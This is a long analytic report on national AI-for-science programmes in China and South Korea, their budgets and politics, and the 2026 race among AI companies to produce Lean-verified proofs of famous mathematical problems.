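On 23 December 2025 the network added an agent that plans and runs scientific calculations from requests in ordinary Chinese, according to Xinhua's *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025). If a chemist asks how quickly lithium moves through a new battery material, for example, the agent splits the question into calculations, finds computers to run them on, starts the right simulation packages, analyses the results and writes a report. It can draw on more than 120 specialised knowledge bases and supports nearly 100 standard workflows, in fields such as materials science, biotechnology and industrial simulation.

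The claim that this turns a day's work into about an hour comes from the network itself. China Science Daily printed it the day after the launch, Xinhua repeated it from there, and the South China Morning Post attributed it to SCNet in an article that The Star also published as *China launches super-powered AI science system*. None of these reports says which tasks the network timed or whether anyone checked the answers. The claim is believable for routine jobs, because researchers lose hours converting files, choosing settings and working out why a job crashed, and an agent can do much of that. But an agent doesn't make the simulations themselves run faster, and the claim doesn't show that Chinese science as a whole now moves eight or ten times faster.

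The Star also reports that the agent does not need constant human oversight, and warns that an AI controlling national supercomputers could leak personal data or details of weapons. In July 2026 the network invited universities and companies to contribute agents, models and tools over six months, according to Yicai Global (2026). These contributions should make the service more useful, but each outside tool also gives attackers another way in.

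### What Chinese scientific AI has produced

The result that outsiders can check most thoroughly is in pure mathematics. In spring 2026 a team centred on Peking University used two AI agents to settle a question that the American mathematician D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and the team has published the full proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

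The question concerns rings, which are systems of objects that can be added and multiplied, and ideals, which are special subsets of a ring. Anderson's rings have a single largest ideal, m. The definitions use sequences of ideals A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each inside the one before, with A as the part common to all of them. A ring is quasi-complete if, for every such sequence and every whole number k, some ideal in the sequence lies inside A + mᵏ. Loosely speaking, the sequence must get arbitrarily close to A. A ring is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for every sequence where A contains only zero. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is also quasi-complete.

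It does not, and the first agent, Rethlas, found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. It inferred from the literature that it only needed a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient (a simpler ring made by treating some elements as zero) that is not weakly quasi-complete. It drafted three plans and, while attempting them, found a theorem by Jensen through a search engine that the team had built to cover 13.6 million mathematical statements. The theorem describes which rings can result from filling in the missing limits of a certain kind of ring with unique factorisation, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions. Rethlas chose the ring of power series in x, y and z in which x² = yz. Factorisation is not unique in this ring but is unique in the smaller ring that Jensen's theorem provides, and this difference produces the quotient Rethlas needed.

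The second agent, Archon, then spent about 80 hours translating the argument into Lean. It wrote about 19,000 lines, filled gaps in the original papers and rebuilt part of the proof after finding its own mistake. The team estimates that a human expert would have needed several months. People supplied only the paywalled papers that the agent could not access. The translation used about 70% of the weekly allowance on three $200-a-month Claude subscriptions, worth roughly $100.

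Those subscriptions make it harder to call this a national achievement. Rethlas ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Archon on Anthropic's Claude Code, with Google's Gemini answering quick questions. The Chinese contribution was the search engines and the organisation of the agents, which has some value. On an unpublished problem about algebraic groups, Rethlas found an essentially correct proof with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its own website, got it completely wrong. One problem is thin evidence, but the ScienceOne agent's scores also suggest that Chinese teams build good research systems and often get the best results by using American models in them.

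Outside mathematics, most of the reported gains are in speed. Goodrich cites Chinese reports that AI simulations at a fusion institute in Chengdu cut the preparation for each experimental pulse from several days to half an hour. According to the ScienceOne slides, a specialist model computes the air pressure on a high-speed train in seconds, while conventional software takes five hours. 帅 and 褚 (2025), of state television, report that the search for certain drug targets now runs at more than ten times its former speed. Nearly all such figures come from the institutions that built the tools.

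Goodrich also cites two broader studies with contrasting findings. The European Commission concluded in 2025 that China had overtaken the United States and the European Union in the volume, novelty and impact of AI-driven research. A January 2026 study by researchers in Chicago and Beijing found that natural-science papers that relied heavily on AI were less original, led to less follow-up work and clustered in fields with plenty of existing data. Both can be true, since China may lead in a kind of research that is less original on average. The second finding is awkward for both governments because their plans reward scientists for using AI.

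E sees another weakness in how Chinese teams choose their questions. E told the August congress that AI specialists lead many of the projects, although the valuable questions should come from scientists in the field, and that too few people know both AI and the science.

### What China spends

The OECD reported in March 2026 that China now spends about as much as the United States on research of all kinds, at more than $1 trillion a year each, according to AP's *China surpasses US in research spending* (2026). When the figures are adjusted for purchasing power, China is ahead, because the same money hires more scientists in Shanghai than in Boston. This adjustment makes sense for salaries, but it overstates China's spending on imported equipment, which laboratories buy at world prices.

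These totals cover everything from car design to cancer research, and in both countries they include company spending. They are good evidence that China can afford a large programme of scientific AI, but they don't show how large its programme is.

No national total for AI for Science alone has come to light, though one may exist. The available figures measure other things:

- Goodrich reports over $160 million for a set of fusion research projects. Some of them use AI to control the hot gas inside a reactor, but others cover such matters as finding vacuum leaks by remote control.
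- State-backed fusion companies have received about $4 billion in two years, nearly all of it presumably for fusion itself.
- The Henan government cites a market-research estimate of $4.5 billion for AI for Science in 2025. This is a worldwide figure for a market, so it says nothing about Chinese public spending.

The 2026 call for projects also gives no sums, but it requires applicants to find at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the central government, and it encourages local governments and companies to contribute. A published central budget would therefore cover at most a fifth of the projects' cost, and comparing it with the US Energy Department's $434 million would make the Chinese effort look much smaller than it is. Counting the matching funds in full could overstate the effort, because they may consist of staff and computers that a university already had, much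 like the relabelled money in Genesis.

### Is SCNet an answer to Genesis?

The Star's headline presents the SCNet agent as a challenge to Trump's Genesis Mission, but the article also describes Genesis as Washington's answer to AI Plus. The dates give little support to either claim.

| | SCNet and its agent | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 23 December 2025 (agent) | 24 November 2025 |
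| Earlier stages | Network launched in 2023 and opened to users in April 2024 | Biden-era FASST proposal |
| Stated aim | Shared computing and easier access for researchers | Faster science and American technological dominance |
| Pressure it cites | Foreign restrictions on Chinese computing | Global competition for technological leadership |

China could have changed the timing or wording of its announcement in the 29 days after Genesis launched, but it could hardly have built an agent with nearly 100 workflows on top of 30 computing centres in that time. CAS had released a similar agent for scientific software seven months earlier, and Beijing's draft plan was ten months older than Genesis. The American programme also seems to have earlier origins, since FASST came before AI Plus and the three months between AI Plus and Genesis were a short time to develop a programme of that size.

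The aims also differ. The consortium's white paper is largely about sharing computers and finding a business model to pay for them, whereas Trump spoke of dominance when he launched Genesis. But rivalry matters to the Chinese side too. The ScienceOne slides describe the project's mission as seizing the strategic high ground in AI for research, and the programme behind the 2026 call aims to make China the world leader in AI, with uses in national defence. American restrictions on hardware, which began years before Genesis, also shaped SCNet.

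If Genesis has influenced Chinese policy, it more likely influenced the 2026 call, which came later and closely resembles the American platform in combining research agents, AI-ready data and linked computing. But any programme that uses AI to run experiments on national supercomputers needs those parts, and Chinese planners had been working on all of them before Trump signed his order.

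## South Korea's state-funded AI models

The American and Chinese programmes described so far start from research and add AI to it, whereas South Korea has mostly started with general AI models. More than half of the science ministry's AI budget for 2027 is for top-tier general models and the technology behind them, and officials expect scientific uses to follow once the country has a good enough model. The policy consists of a contest among Korean companies, which began in August 2025, and a much larger frontier programme due to start in March 2027.

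### The contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT is running a contest to give Korea its own foundation model, a general model that companies and public bodies can adapt to many tasks. It chose five teams, from LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver, the games company NCSoft and the start-up Upstage. The ministry supplies them with chips and data, and about every six months a panel of judges eliminates the weakest. Eliminated teams lose their chips. Some Koreans nicknamed the contest after the television series *Squid Game*, and NDTV used the nickname in the title of its report, *Korea Kicks Off AI Squid Game*.

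Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, sets out the two main requirements in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (2026). A team must do the core work itself, including the design, data and first large round of training. Its model must also perform about 95% as well as the world's best models in mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and agent tasks.

Korean models are compared with models from the previous six months, so the target moves, according to 이 (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. If the best model scores 80 on some test, a Korean model needs 76, or 95% of that score. If a new leader scores 90 half a year later, the Korean model needs 85.5, and a team that has improved by eight points in the meantime is 1.5 points further from the target.

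In January 2026 the judges eliminated two teams rather than the expected one. NCSoft's model performed too poorly, and Naver's team had used part of an existing Chinese model, which officials said broke the rules. A rival had accused Upstage of copying the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, but apologised after Upstage held a public session to verify its work. Critics also pointed to similarities between SK Telecom's design and a Chinese one. Officials saw no reason to disqualify Upstage or SK Telecom. These decisions suggest that a team may borrow a published design, as most developers do, but may not use parts that someone else has trained.

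LG's K-Exaone had the highest score in that round. SK Telecom's A.X K1 was about twice as large, with 519 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The ministry planned to add a replacement team, but after the second stage in August 2026 only LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were left. The third stage runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry will pick two winners in February.

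### How Mythos changed the policy

Until spring 2026 the ministry's strategy was to build specialised models for fields in which Korea is strong, such as manufacturing. In April Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, which could find old security flaws in software by itself. Koreans refer to the alarm that followed as the "Mythos shock".

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, later told parliament that work on a Korean frontier model began that month because of Mythos, and that talks with the budget authorities followed in May, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*. Bae announced the change of strategy on 29 May. Kukmin Ilbo's *배경훈 “한국도 미토스급 AI 프런티어 모델 개발할 것”* (2026) reports that he argued models like Mythos had changed the question, and that countries with frontier models would lead in basic science and advanced technology.

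Foreigners then faced two separate restrictions on access.

- **Anthropic's limited release, from April 2026.** Anthropic shared Mythos with selected partners through a programme called Glasswing. A Korean industry official quoted by 고, of the Herald Business newspaper, feared that these partners would hear first about the flaws it found, leaving Korean companies behind from the start.
- **The US government's export ban, by 17 June 2026.** It covered two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and 고 describes it as barring foreign use. The article mentions no exemption for allies and no end date. A month later, Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, called it a "brief US clampdown", so Washington had presumably relaxed it within weeks.

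Relaxing the ban did not give Korea access to Mythos. On 23 October Bae admitted to parliament that the country still had none.

Bae announced the move to a frontier model before the reports of the export ban, so the ban probably didn't cause that decision. Its effect on a smaller project is clearer. On 16 July Bae promised a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models on security data. Park links this plan directly to the clampdown.

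The ban may also have helped Bae get money for the frontier model. In July he was still trying to persuade other ministries, and by 1 September the cabinet had approved a budget that included the funding. At a press conference covered by The Korea Times, he argued that governments would increasingly control the best models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons", and that China might also close its open ones. But the government had another reason to approve the money that summer, because a semiconductor boom had brought in far more tax than it expected.

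The ban's effect on other American allies is harder to find. Park says Japan, Britain, Canada and the European Union are investing in their own models and computing, but NDTV had already listed France, Japan and Canada among the countries with such plans in January, three months before Mythos. The ban gave these governments a better argument for what many of them were already doing.

### The frontier programme

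The ministry's budget proposal in September set aside about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for the frontier programme. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, gives the details:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | 3.85 trillion won |
| About one trillion tokens of high-quality training data | 0.8 trillion won |
| Recruiting AI researchers | 0.025 trillion won |

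Chips take up more than four-fifths of the money, but data spending would grow much faster. The ministry's budget for data to train Korean models would rise nearly 27-fold from 30 billion won in 2026, while spending on computing would nearly double. The recruitment money is for attracting 20 leading researchers from abroad, at 1.25 billion won each, according to *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026).

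The government will invest the money in exchange for shares, so that the public can benefit if the model makes a profit. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that companies must add a corresponding amount of private money. If that means matching the public money one to one, the total would be about 9.4 trillion won. Opposition politicians speak of a 16-trillion-won company, which assumes that the state will own only 30%. The ministry has not decided how much the state will own or whether there will be a special company.

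Single companies, consortia and special-purpose companies can all apply, and the ministry wants start-ups and universities to be able to play leading roles. The ministry planned to open applications as soon as parliament approved the budget and to choose a lead developer as early as February, according to The Standard. The two winners of the contest won't get a place automatically, though the ministry is considering giving them some preference.

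### Ten thousand chips

In July Bae said Korean developers were each receiving support worth roughly 500 to 735 chips, and that a model of Mythos's class would need about 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. That is 14 to 20 times as many. The ministry has since made plans to increase the support in the third stage.

| | Chips per team | All teams together |
|---|---|---|
| Support in July 2026 | 500–735 | 1,500–2,205 (the three remaining teams) |
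| Contest, third stage | About 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Two winners in 2027, original plan | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frontier programme | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column shows that much of the jump comes from giving all the chips to one project. The country would be using a little more than three times as many chips as in the third stage, while the chosen developer would have ten times as many as any team has now. Vera Rubin chips are also a newer generation than the third stage's B200 chips, so computing power would increase by more than the number of chips.

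Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, defends this concentration. He says the ministry asked the companies in the contest whether giving each of them more chips would be enough, and they answered that competing at the frontier would require pooled resources. The companies have an interest in a larger programme, but their answer is plausible. Bae expects the frontier model to have between two and ten trillion parameters, compared with 300 billion to one trillion for the contest models, and 1,000 chips would take far too long to train a model that large.

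### Did parliament pass the budget?

South Korea set its science ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The ministry will receive 29.7 trillion won, about a quarter more than in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). This includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent.

The ministry's summary does not name the frontier programme, but SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* reports that the summary was only about two pages long. The three items in the September proposal add up to 4.675 trillion won, which rounds to 4.7 or truncates to 4.6, and Korean reporters had used both figures before the vote. The programme therefore seems to have survived largely intact.

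The money comes from a new Future Fund, which channels extra tax revenue from the semiconductor industry into growth and regional development. The main opposition party wanted to use that revenue to pay off government debt. As a compromise, parliament created the fund but lowered from 30% to 20% the share of its spending that the government can change without a vote, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026). Parliament also removed 6.4 trillion won of projects from the fund, much of it by moving 11 programmes, such as child allowances and marriage grants, to other parts of the budget, according to Edaily's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026).

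Korea's programme thus depends on spending by the foreign AI companies it wants to compete with. They buy Korean memory chips, the chipmakers pay more tax, and the government spends some of that revenue on a Korean competitor. In the September proposal, 8.3 trillion won of the ministry's budget came from the Future Fund. Without that money, the budget would have been about 10% lower than in 2026, although the ministry may have moved some older programmes into the fund. If demand for memory falls, the government will have less money for AI just as the chips it has bought begin to age.

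### Money for science itself

K-Moonshot, Korea's counterpart to the Genesis Mission, uses AI to work on national research missions. The ministry started it in the first half of 2026, and Bae promised to support ambitious, mission-driven research through it, according to Money Today's *배경훈 "韓 '미토스' 만들 수 있어…AI 인프라 투자 가속해야"* (2026). The main Korean reports on the 2027 budget don't give a separate figure for K-Moonshot. They mention autonomous agents as a general technology, not specifically as tools for running research.

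The clearest figure for scientific AI comes from a year earlier, when the ministry's 2026 budget proposal set aside 600 billion won for using AI in scientific research, about 12% of its AI spending. ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, 내년 예산 23.7조원…"AI 분야 30% 증액* lists new funding for AI in science and technology and for centres that combine AI with biology. At recent exchange rates the total is between $400 million and $450 million, close to the US Energy Department's $434 million for the first year of Genesis. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but the sum is large for a much smaller country. *과기정통부 내년 예산안 23조7000억원…반도체·AI에 쏟아붓는다* (유, 2025) reports that the ministry also planned to buy 9,000 chips for the sixth national supercomputer. That is nearly as many as it now wants for the frontier model.

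In 2027 another 1.3 trillion won will go to seven "SEED" projects, which include fusion, small nuclear reactors, quantum technology and biotechnology. Genesis covers many of the same subjects. Most of the SEED money will presumably pay for reactors, equipment and laboratories, so not all of it counts as spending on AI.

Korea's total research budget will grow by 11% to 39.4 trillion won, whereas the Trump administration wanted to cut research budgets while it promoted Genesis. According to *내년 정부 예산 3대 메가프로젝트·AI·7대 시드 프로젝트에 집중* (유, 2026), the September proposal raised AI spending by 84% but funding for basic research and the wider research system by just under 10%. The ministry also wants to fund 18,000 individual basic-research projects instead of 15,300. Its budget for them would grow more slowly than their number, so the average grant would shrink by about 8%, from 148 million to 136 million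 won.

### Science or cybersecurity?

Bae told parliament on 6 October that Korea needed the frontier programme to solve problems that humanity had not been able to solve and to defend itself against cyberattacks, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가*. The ministry's statement also mentions national security and major challenges facing humanity.

Nearly all of the detailed argument for the programme is about cybersecurity. Mythos prompted the programme because it could find and exploit software flaws. Bae says the ministry then concluded that models at the contest's level could not provide an adequate defence. Officials have made no comparable argument for science. They have not said which problems the model should solve, which laboratories would test its ideas or why a specialised scientific model would not be enough. The budget's three items cover chips, data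 and AI researchers, but not experiments. A strong general model might still help scientists a great deal, though so far this is only a hope.

Even the security argument is open to doubt, because Bae said in July that developers could fine-tune existing Korean models to find "a wide range of vulnerabilities". He could still be right that matching Mythos takes something much larger. But the frontier project will not start until almost a year after Mythos appeared, and training will take time, so Korea will need another defence in the meantime.

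Both purposes reflect South Korea's wish not to depend on other countries. In The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026), Bae argues that Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations. The export ban made this argument more convincing because it showed that the US could cut off an ally at short notice.

### The critics and the minister's replies

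Opposition politicians first criticised how the government made the decision. Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party says that the ministry secured 4.7 trillion won with a three-page explanation and could produce neither minutes nor a draft of the plan, according to 송, in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*. He suspects favouritism and compares the project with Daejang-dong, a notorious property-development scandal. Bae replied that he had proposed the programme himself, without an order from the president. He said the ministry had first wanted to give the work to the two winners of the contest, but switched to an open call because a jump from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like a gift to them. This answers part of the favouritism charge but doesn't excuse the poor records, and Bae conceded that some of the discussions had been very casual.

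Lee Seong-yeob thinks the two programmes duplicate each other. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, he predicts that companies and public bodies will choose the frontier model once it exists, so he doubts the contest still has a purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying for the same data twice and suggests improving the existing models instead of starting again. Bae answers that the contest serves industry and public services, while the frontier model is for harder problems. This division is reasonable because smaller models are cheaper to run, and Choi agrees that they have their own uses. But Bae weakened his case when he called the frontier programme separate on 6 October, then told parliament on 23 October that he did not consider the two separate.

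The timetable makes the overlap worse. Applications for the frontier programme were due to open in December, two months before the contest ends, so the three teams must decide whether to apply before they know whether they have won.

Other critics say the government keeps replacing one unreachable target with another. The lawmaker Lee Jun-seok pointed out that the contest's models were already supposed to come within 5% of the best, and complained that the programmes' names change while the goals keep growing. He also asked why the state always buys chips when even OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies. The budget minister, Park Hong-geun, replied that economic security is uncertain and that Korea should own the basics, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이준석 "4.7조 프론티어 AI, 한국 전략 안 보여…'젠슨황 공화국' 됐나*. Owning chips protects the country if a foreign supplier cuts it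 off, but the state bears the loss as they become outdated.

Ryu accepts part of the criticism. He calls 95% of the frontier a vague standard and says experts are helping the ministry find a more concrete one. He thinks it is unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies, but that Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models with enough private money. President Lee Jae Myung promised more in a budget speech on 2 November: a model with the "highest performance in the world", according to Al Bayan's *كوريا الجنوبية تقر أكبر ميزانية في تاريخها بـ 610 مليارات دولار*. The government can't judge applicants properly until it decides which of these goals it wants to pursue.

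Ryu's goal is easier to reach but harder to justify, since anyone can already download the best Chinese open models for free. Bae's warning that China may stop releasing them is a partial justification. Korea could keep using the versions it had already downloaded, but they would gradually become outdated, and it would need people who know how to build a successor. On this view, the programme mainly serves to keep that expertise in the country, so it could be worthwhile even if the first model disappoints.

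It is still uncertain whether 10,000 chips would be enough. Bae has said that the government's entire AI budget is about what one large American technology company invests. 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*, reports that he has also told parliament that resources are only one of several conditions for a model like Mythos, which is strong in coding and reasoning. Bae still considers Korea the only country besides the United States and China that could build one.

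## How companies compete through scientific results

While South Korea planned its frontier model, the leading American developers competed to solve famous problems in mathematics. Between September and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, in one case since 1859. Mathematics suits this competition because people already agree on which problems are hard, and a computer can check a proof in about a day.

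| Date (2026) | Developer | Result | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes: the speed of a fluid can grow without limit | Paper and Lean code |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Solutions or progress on 372 groups of problems | 722 manuscripts, many with Lean code |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Proof of the Kakeya conjecture; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The model's output |
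| 26 October | OpenAI | Yang–Mills theory exists | Nothing at first |
| 20 November | Anthropic | Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |
| 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | VP ≠ VNP | Proofs with Lean code |
| 2 December | Google DeepMind | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Two papers |

The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn round, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that certain problems have no fast algorithm. The Riemann hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem in computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Radar Digital reported on DeepMind's papers, which are about number theory. Every developer in the table is American-owned, so these results are evidence about rivalry between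 companies but provide little evidence about the gap between countries.

### From a rumour to a proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI proved that such a flow can break down. In its example, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite and the outside force on it stays smooth.

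OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the company's effort to 1 September, when its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that OpenAI was curious whether its own could do the same. The rumour was wrong, so OpenAI was racing to match a result that its rivals did not have. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had instead solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

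OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved another version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and used its coding agent Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It finished about 88 hours after the start, at a cost of several million dollars, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean.

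Both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians working in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their method, which combines infinitely many well-behaved flows into one whose speed becomes infinite. Each flow needs only a smooth outside force, but the sum of these forces may not be smooth. The prize problem requires a smooth force, so the AI systems still had to overcome this obstacle.

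The race may have brought a Navier–Stokes result only a few months sooner than it would otherwise have come. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But by then they could study OpenAI's proof, and they might have needed longer without it.

### What a Lean check guarantees

The companies could release proofs this quickly because of Lean. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. Anyone who skips a step has to mark the gap with the word "sorry", so gaps are easy to find. Readers therefore don't need to trust the model that wrote the code.

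People must still check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. A wrong definition of a smooth flow, for example, could produce a valid proof of a different statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, members of the Lean community used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, their shared library of formal mathematics. They then ran separate proof checkers over the code. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, within a day.

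Even when the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, the paper can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the school-level theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong.

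They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and has to limit how wildly the solution φ can vary. The paper claims that bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives are enough to control m derivatives of φ, but the Lean code needs bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

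The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because its calculation is cruder. Both versions split F into waves of different frequencies k, and solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of roughly |k|. With m + 4 derivatives, the resulting terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for their sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.

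This doesn't affect the theorem, because the code reaches the same conclusion with the weaker estimate. A second mismatch, in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, is more serious. The code's bound depends on a quantity absent from the paper's, and the argument behind it is different. The paper's version could therefore contain a mistake that Lean's check would not have caught. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it does. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

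Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, and checking a particular paper can be easy. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the first mismatch, it confirmed the problem in under four minutes, so OpenAI could have made the same comparison before publishing. *Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, suggests giving each notion and lemma in the text a matching item in the code so that readers can compare the two.

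### Rivals working on the same theorem

Buckmaster and OpenAI made their announcements within 12 hours of each other, and the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP came out on the same day. The best models have similar abilities, so knowing which problem to try is very valuable. After OpenAI published ten results in August, people soon got two earlier models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, to prove one of them in an ordinary chat window, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The September rumour shows that even a false report of success can prompt a rival to start work.

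Publishing a method helps competitors even more. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann work, as described by thezvi, begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about a technique named after the mathematician Stepanov, and the finished proof also derives from Stepanov's work. OpenAI's publication therefore probably helped its main rival achieve a bigger result within six weeks, which gives every company a reason to publish less.

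The competition was hard on people who worked at a normal pace. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked Euler proof by 22 August and planned to write it up properly. When word of it reached OpenAI, the two mathematicians rushed out three papers, and Buckmaster apologised for one of them as "AI slop". Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a long draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, and it will come second even if it is correct.

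Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had got its line of research from their work, and whether private material from their use of Codex had contributed. He alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to take Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge works for Anthropic. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It offered them a joint release and recognises that they solved their version of the Euler problem first.

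The proofs differ significantly, and OpenAI's Euler result has no outside force, while theirs does. This makes copying unlikely, but a useful hint remains possible, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The suspicion alone can make researchers more secretive. In *Getting Access*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes that a recent physics workshop restricted some panels to academics. Many participants feared that the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models.

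### Proofs that nobody understands yet

The 722 manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published 372 groups of results, or roughly one for every eleven problems. Nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort.

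A day later OpenAI removed three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error, and it has revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers can't have found every mistake in a day, and only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions at that point, so this low error rate is probably an underestimate.

The Riemann proof is certainly correct, but Alpöge published only the Lean code, so mathematicians have little to read. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that he had held back a Claude-written text of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. He later apologised for a joke about that page count, so the real length is unclear. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the code, said "we just don't know what the proof is".

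Mathematicians value a proof mainly for methods they can use elsewhere. So far, the AI proofs that experts have traced rely heavily on earlier human work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. This suggests that the models contributed an enormous amount of skilled work to research programmes that people had already started. The Riemann proof may be different. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, thought at first glance that its ingredients were completely unlike those of OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory.

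### The proof that OpenAI held back

Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the theory makes mathematical sense and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model proved the first of these.

OpenAI had a written proof on 9 September but announced it only on 26 October. In a statement quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the company said it had waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. Even then it gave the 1,147-page text only to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be sure the proof was correct before releasing it. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code without the text, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.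 They released the text later in November, after much criticism.

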